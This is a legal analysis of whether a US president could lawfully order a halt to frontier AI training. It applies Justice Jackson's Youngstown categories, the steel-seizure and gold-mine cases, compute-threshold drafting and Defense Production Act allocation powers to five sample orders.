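# Applying the Youngstown steel-seizure framework to a presidential order halting AI training

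## The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

American courts use the Youngstown framework to decide whether a president had the legal power to act as he did. It comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to block President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson, who was in the majority, wrote that the extent of a president's power depends on what Congress has done on the subject. He sorted cases into three categories: Congress has authorised the action, left the matter open, or opposed the action. A court would apply the same categories to a halt order, which would tell American companies to stop training frontier AI models (the most capable ones) for a stated time. Although a halt order would make companies stop work and Truman made them keep producing, both involve a president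 commanding private industry in the name of national safety, and a court would want to know where he got the power.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress have passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has passed again over his veto. Congress often uses statutes to give some of its power to the president or an agency, on conditions it sets. Lawyers call this delegation. An executive order is a written directive that the president signs, normally addressed to his own officials. Because nobody votes on it, it can only use power the president already has, and it has no legal force unless a statute or the Constitution gives him that power.

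### The seizure

The steel companies' contracts with the United Steelworkers of America expired on 31 December 1951, during the Korean War, with no new contract agreed. The companies wanted government approval for steep price rises, ostensibly to cover higher wages, and talks stalled when the federal price office cut back their demands, according to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could recommend terms but not impose them, and the union postponed its strike while the board worked. The board proposed a settlement in March 1952. The union accepted it but the companies refused, and the union then called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April.

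A few hours before that deadline, on 8 April, Truman signed Executive Order 10340. The text, available from the Truman Library as *Executive Order 10340*, is typical of executive orders. It opens with "whereas" clauses giving the reasons: a national emergency that Truman had proclaimed in 1950, the fighting in Korea, and the need for steel in nearly every weapon. It then states the president's authority and lists numbered commands. These directed the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of whichever mills he thought necessary and run them. Sawyer could set pay and working conditions. The existing managers would stay in place unless he decided otherwise, and he had to return the plants once national defence no longer required him to hold them. He then issued his own orders making the company presidents operating managers for the United States.

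As authority for the seizure, Truman cited "the Constitution and laws of the United States" and his position as commander in chief, but no specific statute. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, saying that Congress could reject it. Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest, sued Sawyer, and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops the challenged conduct while the case continues. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction on 2 June, less than eight weeks after the seizure.

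By then the government had conceded that no statute authorised Truman's seizure of the steel mills. One law provided for taking property, but his lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis, so they had to argue that the Constitution gave him the power.

### Black's rule and Frankfurter's history

Justice Hugo Black wrote the majority opinion, which dealt with the constitutional question in three and a half pages, as Bellia notes in *Executive Power in Youngstown's Shadows* (2002). Black wrote that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself. He found that no statute authorized the seizure, either expressly or by fair implication. The government also relied on three passages of Article II, the part of the Constitution that deals with the presidency, and Black rejected each. He held that the president's command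 of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production, which was a job for lawmakers. The grant of "executive power" did not authorize the seizure either. Nor did the duty to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, since a duty to carry out laws assumes that someone else makes them.

Black thought the order resembled a statute because Truman had given reasons for a policy, proclaimed the policy as a rule, and authorized an official to write further rules. In Black's view, such a law had to come from Congress, which kept its power to make one even if earlier presidents had seized businesses without authority.

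Only Justice William Douglas took up this reasoning whole. He added an argument about money. Even a one-week seizure obliges the government to pay the owner, only Congress can raise revenue, and therefore only Congress can authorise a seizure or ratify one afterwards. (An order that left AI companies in possession of their own computers would give that argument less to work with.)

Felix Frankfurter joined Black's opinion but thought the line between the branches was more complicated than Black suggested. In his view, the Constitution's words take some of their meaning from how the government has operated. If presidents have done something without a break for many years, and Congress has known about it and never objected, a court may treat the practice as a "gloss" on the executive power. His benchmark was *United States v. Midwest Oil* (1915), in which the Court had let President Taft withdraw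 public oil lands that Congress had opened to private buyers. Presidents had made 252 withdrawals of that general kind over 80 years.

Frankfurter then counted seizures of industry. President Wilson had made eleven during the First World War, all of them at least purportedly under statutes. Franklin Roosevelt had made twelve before Congress gave him a general seizure power in June 1943. Three of those had support in existing law, and six came after Congress declared war. The other three were isolated seizures between June and December 1941, far short of the 252 withdrawals in 80 years.

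Congress's past actions hurt Truman more. Frankfurter found that Congress had authorised seizures at least 16 times since 1916, always with limits such as a fixed period, a defined emergency, a named agency or detailed rules on compensation. In 1947, when the wartime seizure powers had just lapsed and coal and telephone strikes were fresh in memory, Congress was writing the Labor Management Relations Act (the Taft-Hartley Act). A member of the House proposed an amendment that would have let the president seize an industry facing a shutdown when necessary to protect public health and security. The House rejected it by more than three to one. In the Senate, Robert Taft argued that a standing power of seizure would interfere with collective bargaining, because whichever side expected better terms from the government would stop negotiating. He preferred to wait for an actual emergency and pass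 a law for that emergency only.

The Act as passed gave the president milder powers. He could appoint a board of inquiry, ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days, and then report to Congress with recommendations. Congress had passed the Act over Truman's veto, and Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* says that people saw it as hostile to labour. This may help to explain why he did not use it in 1952. Frankfurter concluded that Congress had withheld the power of seizure as firmly as if it had written the prohibition into the Act.

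Frankfurter also left some questions undecided, including whether a president could make a short, explicitly temporary seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. That passage is important for anyone drafting a halt order, though he did not indicate how he would have answered the question.

### Jackson's categories

Jackson had spent years defending presidential power as Franklin Roosevelt's solicitor general and then attorney general. He found the traditional sources almost useless because the respected authorities for and against presidential power "largely cancel each other". He began instead with the relation between the president and Congress, and offered what he called a "somewhat over-simplified grouping" of situations.

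In category one, the president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because he has all the power the Constitution gives him plus all that Congress can delegate. A court strongly presumes that the action is valid, and the challenger bears a heavy burden of showing otherwise. If the court still strikes the action down, that usually means the federal government as a whole lacks the power to take it.

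In category two, Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. The president must rely on his own constitutional powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, or in which it is uncertain who does. Jackson accepted that a passive Congress may in practice invite a president to act. He expected the outcome of such cases to depend more on the pressure of events than on legal theory, so this category offers little guidance to anyone planning ahead.

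Category three covers measures "incompatible with the expressed or implied will of Congress". Presidential power is then at "its lowest ebb", because the president can rely only on his own constitutional powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject. A court can uphold such a measure only by ruling that the Constitution bars Congress from acting on the subject.

Jackson took little more than a page to place the steel seizure in category three by elimination. The government conceded that Congress had not authorized the seizure, which ruled out category one. Category two did not apply because Congress had already legislated on the seizure of private property. It had set out three policies in statutes, and Truman had not followed the terms of any of them.

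| Statute | What Congress let the president do | What Truman did in 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act of 1948 | Seize a plant that failed to fill compulsory government orders for defence goods | Placed no such orders with the mills |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | Acquire property for defence through condemnation, a formal process of compulsory purchase | Began no condemnation proceedings |
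| Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 | Appoint a board of inquiry, seek an injunction of up to 80 days against a strike, then report to Congress | Used the Wage Stabilization Board instead |

For the history of the Taft-Hartley Act, including the rejected amendment, Jackson simply adopted what his colleagues had written. That left category three.

Justice Tom Clark, who agreed with the result but did not join Black's opinion, stressed that the first statute was available to Truman and could work quickly. In September 1918 the government had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania factory and seized it the same day. Truman's lawyers never explained why he had not tried this. Under Clark's rule, a president must follow the procedures Congress has laid down for the type of crisis he faces. If Congress has laid down none, his power depends on how grave the crisis is. A president who bypasses a statutory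 procedure is therefore in a weaker legal position than one for whom Congress provided none.

### What a category settles

After placing the seizure in category three, Jackson still had to ask whether the president had any constitutional power left once Congress's powers were subtracted. He considered the three clauses the government relied on. If the grant of "executive power" already contained every conceivable executive power, he could not see why the framers had listed particular ones, some of them trifling. As for the commander in chief clause, Congress raises and supports the armies the president commands, and the title does not make him commander "of the country, its industries and its inhabitants". Jackson would read the military power generously when a president turned it against the outside world, but not when a president turned it inward on a lawful dispute between companies and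 workers. Finally, the duty to execute the laws had to be read together with the Fifth Amendment's guarantee that government will not take anyone's property without due process of law.

The category determines how closely a court scrutinises the president's action. Jackson contrasted the "flexible tests" of category two with the "severe tests" of category three. Young (2007), in *Youngstown, Hamdan, and "Inherent" Emergency Presidential Policymaking Powers*, describes the categories as presumptions of validity or invalidity, and argues that they could not by themselves decide even the steel case. A president can lose in category one if Congress has delegated more than the Constitution allows (a loose limit that is rarely a problem in practice) or if the action violates another part of the Constitution, such as the Bill of Rights. A president can also win in category three. No statute could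 take away the power to pardon, for example, and Jackson noted that the Court had recognised an exclusive presidential power to remove certain executive officials.

Bellia goes further and calls the three categories "not a framework at all". She argues that the Constitution either gives the president a power or does not, and that congressional silence cannot create one. She therefore considers talk of fluctuating power misleading, and says it tempts judges to find congressional approval in doubtful places when they should be working out the president's own powers. Her objection has considerable merit, particularly for category two, where Jackson gave future courts almost nothing to apply. It is weaker for the other two, because what Congress has delegated, or forbidden within its own sphere, does change what a president may lawfully do. For a halt order, winning the argument over categories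 only moves the burden. Someone must still show a statute that covers the order or a constitutional power that supports it.

### Emergencies

As a last resort, the government claimed inherent power, meaning power that a president draws from the Constitution without any statute. It argued that the office must carry some authority to meet a crisis as the crisis requires. Jackson's reply is the part of his opinion that bears most directly on a president who believes that an AI training run is about to cause terrible harm.

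Jackson wrote that the framers knew about emergencies but expressly provided for them only by allowing the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during rebellion or invasion. He suspected they had left out other emergency powers on purpose, because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". He pointed to Germany between the wars, where the constitution let the president suspend individual rights when public order was in danger. Governments of every political persuasion used that clause on more than 250 occasions in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that was never lifted. Britain had also fought both world wars under something like a temporary dictatorship, but Parliament had granted the powers, supervised their use and could dismiss the ministers who held them. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government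 only when someone other than the executive controls them.

Congress already provided for emergencies by passing statutes that lie dormant until the president declares one. In 1939 the attorney general had counted 99 such grants of power. Because Congress could grant these powers easily and quickly, Jackson saw no reason for judges to find unwritten ones.

That argument assumes that Congress can act in time. Young considers what follows if it cannot, because an attack has shut it down or the danger will become critical within hours. He imagines a president who imposes a temporary bird flu quarantine until Congress can legislate, in a field where no statute applies. He thinks Jackson's words leave room for that, though a strict reader could say they do not. Other justices were more openly receptive to emergency power. Harold Burton wrote that the Court was not deciding what a president might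 do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and Clark would have let the president's power grow with the gravity of the threat. None of this helps a president who has had months of warning and has asked Congress for nothing. Jackson also warned that no court decision will keep power in Congress's hands if Congress fails to meet a crisis wisely and in time.

### The dissent

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, joined by Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton, thought the majority had paid too little attention to the war. The secretary of defence had sworn that 84% of the national output of certain alloy steel was going into military goods, and that 35% of another type went into ammunition, most of which was going to Korea. Nobody contradicted him. Congress had ordered both a vast military build-up and price controls. A strike would have wrecked the build-up, and buying the companies off with a large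 price increase would have wrecked the price controls. Vinson argued that Truman was executing the laws, because he took the mills to keep both programmes alive until Congress could decide, told Congress at once, and promised to accept its decision.

Vinson also cited earlier presidential seizures. Lincoln had seized railway and telegraph lines without a statute, and Congress had later confirmed the power. In June 1941, before the United States was at war, Roosevelt had seized a strike-bound aircraft plant in California, and his attorney general, Robert Jackson, had strongly defended the seizure's legality. Jackson replied that the 1941 case was different because the aircraft company was under direct contract to the government, the plant held government property, the owners had virtually consented, and a statute had authorised seizing plants that refused government orders. He added that even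 if the precedent were sound, he would not let his own "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge.

Vinson's dissent is strongest on the statutes. Nothing in the Taft-Hartley Act forbade seizure, and the companies admitted that its procedure was optional. Congress had since approved, or at least tolerated, a separate route for defence disputes through the Wage Stabilization Board, and Truman had used it to delay the strike for 99 days, longer than Taft-Hartley could have. The concurring justices treated a refusal to grant a power as if it were a ban on using it, which is a different thing. But Vinson said little about the 1947 vote in which Congress considered seizure for this kind of emergency and rejected it. Without that vote, the majority's case for category three would have been much weaker, because it would have rested only on the existence of other procedures.

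He also complained that the majority had reduced the president to a "messenger-boy" who could do nothing in a disaster but write to Congress. This criticism applies more to Black's opinion than to the others.

### How a lone opinion became the test

No other justice signed Jackson's concurrence. Early critics thought little of the concurrence or the decision. Bellia quotes the constitutional scholar Edward Corwin, who dismissed the decision as "a judicial brick without straw" and Jackson's part in it as "rather desultory". Another early commentator predicted that the decision would be ignored.

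Jackson's concurrence became influential partly because of how the justices divided in 1952. Black's opinion was formally the majority opinion, but all four justices who joined it also wrote separately, and only Douglas among them accepted that the seizure was unlawful simply because it was legislative. Jackson, Frankfurter, Burton and Clark all relied on the conflict between what Truman did and what Congress had provided. By Young's count, those four and the three dissenters left open some emergency power in some circumstances, and all seven recognised that a refusal by Congress might matter. Jackson's categories put these shared views into a form judges can use. Young thinks the categories' simplicity and malleability explain the rest of the concurrence's influence, and he calls it something close to a "de facto majority opinion".

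Jackson's history also mattered, because he had been a lawyer to one strong president before ruling against another and was hard to dismiss as naive about the office. At his confirmation hearing to be chief justice, John Roberts praised Jackson for making that change of role and named the concurrence as the right approach to conflicts between president and Congress. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026) traces the connection between the two men through William Rehnquist, who clerked for Jackson and for whom Roberts later clerked.

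In 2015 the Supreme Court referred to Jackson's "familiar tripartite framework", a phrase quoted in *Sources and Limits for Presidential Power*. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave former presidents broad immunity from criminal prosecution, Chief Justice Roberts cited the steel case about a dozen times, mostly for Jackson's concurrence. *Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* argues that he inverted Jackson's premises. But it concludes that the ruling appears to leave intact the 1952 position on the sources of presidential power. A court reviewing an order to halt AI training would start from that position.

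## Specifying what the order stops and whom it binds

The analysis starts with the text of the halt order because a court must know exactly what the order commands before comparing it with what Congress has enacted. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) includes Truman's whole order as an appendix, and Justice Black based his argument about lawmaking on how Truman's lawyers had drafted it.

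A Second World War order closing gold mines shows how much the wording can matter. In October 1942 the War Production Board, the agency that rationed industrial materials, issued Limitation Order L-208. One paragraph required "nonessential" gold mines to close as fast as possible. The next two barred the mines from using any material or equipment to break new ore after seven days, or for anything beyond basic upkeep after 60 days. The Board cited a statute that let the president allocate scarce materials, and the order's preamble closely followed the statute's language.

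Mine owners sued for compensation, and the judges disagreed about what kind of order it was. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the Court of Claims majority held that it was not an allocation order. The majority reasoned that earlier rules had already cut the mines off from new supplies, and that the Board's real aim was to put miners out of work in the hope that they would move to copper mines. Chief Judge Jones dissented. He agreed that the statute did not authorise the paragraph closing the mines, but he thought the two paragraphs on materials were valid and would have shut the mines by themselves.

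The lawyers drafting a halt order could similarly write it as a command to stop training or as a ban on using certain chips for training. Companies would have to stop either way, but only the second version looks like an allocation of materials.

### The drafting choices

Presidents normally address executive orders to officials, as Truman did, so the addressee is weak evidence of whom an order binds. A court would ask who must obey it. If only federal agencies must, the president is directing his own subordinates and needs little authority beyond his office. If a private company must, he needs a statute or a constitutional power that covers private conduct. The order must also identify the companies it binds. The Truman Library's copy of the steel order ends with a list of companies and their addresses, whereas the War Production Board defined a class of mines and exempted small ones. Defining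 a class would cover AI developers unknown to the government, but it would also make the order look more like a statute, a resemblance Black objected to in the steel order.

The order can stop training, release or both. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on both the development and the deployment of frontier systems. The sample orders here cover only training, which is probably harder to halt lawfully. A release involves customers, often foreign ones, which gives the government a basis for acting under trade law, but a company training a model in its own data centre may not be selling or shipping anything.

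The only federal stop so far restricted access to finished models and did not address training. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored them in stages by 1 July.

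The order also needs to define "training." Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back part of one model's training in February and frozen some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in April. The same month OpenAI paused some internal activities involving a model called Astra while continuing to develop it. An order only to "stop training" would leave companies to decide which of these activities it covers.

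A fixed term helps the president because it brings the order closer to the kind of short, self-ending measure whose legality Frankfurter left undecided in 1952. Truman's order had no end date. But a president can renew a 90-day order, and temporary measures tend to last. The gold mines stayed shut for almost 33 months. Ninety days is also long enough for a challenge to succeed, since the steel companies won in less time.

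Finally, the president must decide which power to cite. If he cites a statute, a court will check whether the order meets that statute's conditions, and if it does, the order falls in category one. If he cites only the Constitution, he gives up the easiest route to category one. But citing a statute does not guarantee category one. The Court of Claims, for example, considered what the War Production Board had commanded rather than relying on the Board's citation.

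### Five sample orders

The sample orders combine these choices differently. Each lasts 90 days, and none puts the government in charge of a company.

| Order | What it commands | Who must obey | Authority cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stop every private training run above 10^26 operations | AI developers | The Constitution alone |
| B | Direct AI chips away from such runs | Companies that supply or control the chips | Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law on industrial production for national defence |
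| C | Block computing deals in which a foreign party has an interest | Anyone in the United States making such a deal | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law on foreign property and transactions |
| D | Stop training on federal computers and under federal grants and contracts | Federal agencies and, through their funding terms, grantees and contractors | The president's control of the executive branch, and the terms of the grants and contracts |
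| E | Carry out an agreement between the United States and China to pause | American developers, while China stops its own | The agreement and the president's foreign affairs powers |

Orders A and B could stop many of the same runs, so comparing them is a good test of how much the cited power matters. Order C would cover an American data-centre owner renting chips to a foreign developer, but it might not cover an American company training on its own chips with its own money. Order D doesn't restrict privately funded runs unless they use federal machines, so it is the easiest to defend and would probably stop the fewest runs. Order E could impose the same ban as A, but the president would present it as his country's half of a bargain.

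### What 10^26 operations catches

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The figure of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Biden's order used that figure to decide which models it covered, while the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

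Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed.

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days

The same cluster would pass the EU's threshold in under three days. Over 90 days it could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, so order A would prevent this company from doing roughly three runs of 10^26 operations each. A company with about 32,000 such chips could train on all of them for the 90 days and stay just under the 10^26 limit.

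The order also has to deal with runs already under way. On day 20 the large cluster has performed about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the order forbids only the operations beyond 10^26, the company can train for nine more days. A better order would forbid continuing any run whose planned total exceeds the threshold. The count should also include all earlier training of the same model, or a company could stop at 9 × 10^25, save its work and call the remainder a new run.

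Even a well-drafted compute threshold misses a good deal. Caputo points to gains from letting a model compute for longer when it answers, from training on data generated by other models, and from better algorithms. He was writing when several leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs, and he thought progress might shift to these methods. Whether or not it does, a company could use all of them during a halt without starting a run above 10^26 operations. Companies could also keep releasing models they had already trained. The threshold would also apply to a very large run that produced a harmless model.

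Biden's order also set a threshold for a data centre's capacity, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. The cluster in the example has exactly that capacity. Capacity is easier to check than the number of operations a run has used, because an inspector can count chips before the run begins but has to rely on records to count operations. But a capacity rule would affect everything else the data centre does, including serving existing customers. That makes the order broader than the danger it describes, and a court might well notice. The Court of Claims faulted L-208 for this kind of mismatch between stated purpose and actual effect.

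### Who can already order a halt

Before a president claims a new power to stop AI training, it helps to know whether anyone already has one. Perez surveyed forty instruments written mainly to govern AI, including national and state laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. For each, he recorded whether it contains a binding stop requirement, who holds the power or duty, and what the stop applies to. He counted three kinds of provision as stop requirements: a public authority's power to order a halt, a private party's duty to carry one out, and a duty to build the capacity to halt into the system. He does not claim the list is complete.

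Only seven of the forty have a binding requirement of any kind. They come from the EU, China, South Korea, Vietnam and California, and the powers vary widely:

- In the EU, the European Commission can make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The "stop button" that the AI Act requires on high-risk systems belongs to the business using the system, and no public authority can press it.
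- In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- Vietnamese agencies can require a system's suspension or recall after a serious incident, and Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a service.
- California requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI-made content.

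These binding provisions apply to systems in use, to services or to market availability, and none is aimed at training. The promises to hold back development are all voluntary, made in company policies and in the commitments AI developers gave at Seoul in 2024. Perez also found nothing in force that covers the chips, servers or power supply a system runs on, which are what order B would act on.

Perez's table includes two US federal documents from 2026, Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. For each, he lists the halting provision as "None", the halting authority as "No one" and the target as "Nothing". A third federal document, the risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends that organisations be able to deactivate a misbehaving system, but it is not binding.

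This is good evidence that a president has no AI-specific federal power to halt training. It is weaker evidence about presidential power in general, because Perez looked only at instruments written to govern AI. That excludes the DPA, IEEPA, and export controls, which the government used in June 2026. Jackson's categories depend on what Congress wants, and the two White House documents don't show that because Congress enacted neither of them.

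### A ban compared with a seizure

Truman took possession of the mills, while order A would leave every chip and model with its owner. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests. Under Truman's order, the mills kept making and selling steel, the companies could keep paying dividends and interest, and their existing rights and obligations remained in force unless the commerce secretary decided otherwise. A company under a training ban would keep its property but might be paying for chips it could not use as planned.

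The legal gap is largest on compensation. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court reversed the gold miners' victory, saving the government an estimated $30 million to $60 million. Justice Burton, who had voted against Truman in 1952, wrote that the government had not occupied or used the mines and had no need for the gold, but wanted only to free mining equipment and workers for more essential work. He saw no difference for this purpose between an order to close a mine and an order not to use the equipment in it, since the mine would shut either way.

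If a ban takes no property, the government owes no compensation, and Justice Douglas's argument about money largely no longer applies. But the 1958 ruling may only partly apply. Burton relied on the war, comparing the owners' losses with the lives and freedom that others had given up without payment, and he accepted that regulation can sometimes go far enough to count as a taking. He was also deciding a claim for money, under an order that cited a statute, so his indifference to form does not settle whether a power to allocate materials includes a power to close a business. It also offers little support to order A, which cites no statute.

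Black's objection that the president was making law applies at least as strongly to a ban as it did to the seizure. Truman's order mainly instructed a cabinet officer on running particular plants. Order A would prohibit conduct by a whole class of private companies, as an ordinary statute might.

The president's position under the categories is somewhat stronger here than in the steel case, because the three statutes that put that case in category three do not address a ban on computing, and neither does the 1947 vote against seizing industries. A challenger would need other evidence that Congress opposed a halt. But the president could not rely on the wartime seizures that Chief Justice Vinson listed in dissent, because in those cases the government took over businesses to keep them running.

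## Testing the Defense Production Act as authority for a halt

Order B relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA). The DPA looks like the best route into category one for an order aimed at privately owned chips, because it lets a president command American businesses even when no foreign party is involved. Presidents Biden and Trump have both treated it as a source of power over AI. Its main powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them.

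### What the Act allows

Section 101 lets the president require a company to perform defence contracts ahead of all its other work, and to accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. Officials call a contract with this priority a rated order. According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), agencies regularly use the priority power, including to buy software and IT services.

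The same section lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defence, "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War the government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. Order B would depend on it, since AI chips are materials and data centres are facilities. But the power's limits are largely untested, because presidents have barely used it since Korea, as Rozenshtein notes, citing James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court.

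Under section 101, the president must make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The first is that the material is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". The second is that defence needs for it cannot otherwise be met without disrupting civilian supply enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats these findings as a condition of every use of Title I, which contains section 101, but the statute requires them only for control of general civilian distribution. A rated order for a few thousand chips would not need them, but order B probably would, because it restricts what every large holder of AI chips can do. A drafter might try to avoid the findings by allocating data-centre services, since the condition mentions only materials,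 but a court might well require them anyway.

The definition of national defence is less of an obstacle. It covers programmes for military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling and space, and Congress later added emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The risk that a model could help someone attack a power grid would fit this definition fairly easily. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have subsidised favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". A court would still have to apply the definition Congress has enacted, though Grabow's complaint may be a good reason for Congress to narrow it.

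Section 705 lets the president obtain information from any person when he thinks it necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the Act. He could use it to learn which companies plan training runs above 10^26 operations and where their chips are, but not to stop a run.

The original Act had seven titles, and in 1953 Congress renewed only three of them, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. It let the other four expire, and with them the president's powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. The requisition title had allowed him to take private property for government use whenever he considered it necessary for national defence, according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. A president can no longer cite that title to take possession of AI chips. Order B leaves the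 chips with their owners, so the title's expiry does it limited harm, but the expiry would matter a great deal if officials began removing chips or locking them up.

### How presidents have used the Act on AI

Biden applied the Act to AI in 2023 through Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 required AI companies to report on their training activities, their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He relied on the Act's power to collect information, so the requirement did not stop companies from training.

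Republicans called even Biden's reporting duty "overreach", and the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* argued that it raised concerns about the Act's scope and limits. Mehra (2025) responded to Biden's order with *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief on how a president could lawfully apply the DPA to AI. The critics had some basis for objecting, because section 705 covers information needed to administer or enforce the DPA, and Biden was not using the Act to buy or allocate any AI. A reporting duty attached to order B would be easier to defend, since officials would need the reports to enforce the allocation. Biden's reporting duty ended when Trump revoked his order.

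In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for nearly the opposite of a halt. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to lift its bans on military use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that officials said they might invoke the Act or designate the company a supply chain risk.

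Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and that the legal answer depended on the demand. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model on different contract terms, it could rely on the allocation power's wording about conditions. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model without its safety restrictions, it would be asking for a new product. Baker had already argued that Congress ought to say so clearly if it means to make companies supply things they ordinarily do not. Rozenshtein concluded that the broad allocation language arguably favoured the government on the first demand, though he agreed with another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, that neither side had a "slam dunk".

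The Pentagon's best argument would also support order B. If a president can set the conditions on which a company provides its model, it's easier to argue that he can set the conditions on which a company uses its chips. But no court ruled on the argument before the deadline. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that Trump told all federal agencies on the Friday night to stop using Anthropic's tools. Agencies do not need the DPA to stop buying a product.

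By September, Trump was saying that the Act and existing national security laws already gave the government the power to rein in AI threats, according to Phillips (2026) in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. Experts warned in the same article that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier called the Act one of the most important potential tools for helping to govern AI. Trump's statement is evidence of how his administration reads the Act, but not of what Congress authorised.

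### The argument that allocation includes withholding

The government would start with the word "allocate". Allocating a scarce material means deciding who gets how much of it, and some people may get none. When officials reserved copper for weapons during the Korean War, civilian factories had to go without that copper. The government would also cite the phrase "upon such conditions", because a condition can restrict what people do with their share. Under this reading, the president could let companies keep their chips on condition that they did not use them for training runs above 10^26 operations.

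Other parts of the Act also support the government. Section 101 lets the president decide what is necessary or appropriate, and judges are usually reluctant to question a president's assessment of a security threat. The Act's definition of services includes the development of a critical technology item. Rozenshtein raised that definition when discussing forced retraining, but the government could also call a training run a service and claim the power to allocate it.

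Chief Judge Jones's dissent in the gold mine litigation is probably the closest judicial support. He accepted a ban on using materials under a statute that, like section 101, gave the president power to allocate them.

### The argument that the Act is only about supply

A challenger would reply that the Act exists to get the country things it needs. Title I moves goods towards defence uses, and Title III pays companies to produce more. Recent practice fits that description. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million to expand petroleum production, storage and logistics. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request included about $30.4 billion for DPA work, much of it for chemicals, minerals and munitions. These are Title III programmes, so they are weak evidence of what "allocate" means in Title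 I.

The findings a president must make are better evidence, because they concern material that national defence requires and that the government can't otherwise get enough of without causing hardship. But if the danger is the training run itself, the government needs companies to stop using the chips for training, and doesn't need the chips itself. Leaving them idle for 90 days would serve its purpose equally well. A president could truthfully find that AI chips are scarce, critical and essential to defence, but would struggle to explain how leaving them idle helps to meet a defence requirement for them.

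The Court of Claims majority in the same litigation favours the challenger. The gold mine order was at least meant to move the miners to other work, whereas order B, as it appears in the sample, diverts chips from large training runs without assigning them to anyone else.

Baker's point about clear drafting also applies here. If Congress ought to speak clearly before a president can make a company supply an unfamiliar product, it arguably ought to do so before he can shut down a whole line of research. The major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorisation from Congress for claims to very consequential delegated power, would strengthen this argument.

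The supply argument is the stronger of the two against a bare prohibition, but it is much weaker if the government has a real use for the chips.

### Where order B falls

Order B as written probably falls outside category one. A redrafted version could get in if it gave the chips somewhere to go.

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order for 90 days' use of 70,000 of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example, to search military and power-grid software for security flaws. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, the other 30,000 chips could perform about 9.3 × 10^25 operations in that time, so the owner could not start and finish a run of 10^26 operations within the 90 days. The order would have halted the run as a side effect of a routine purchase.

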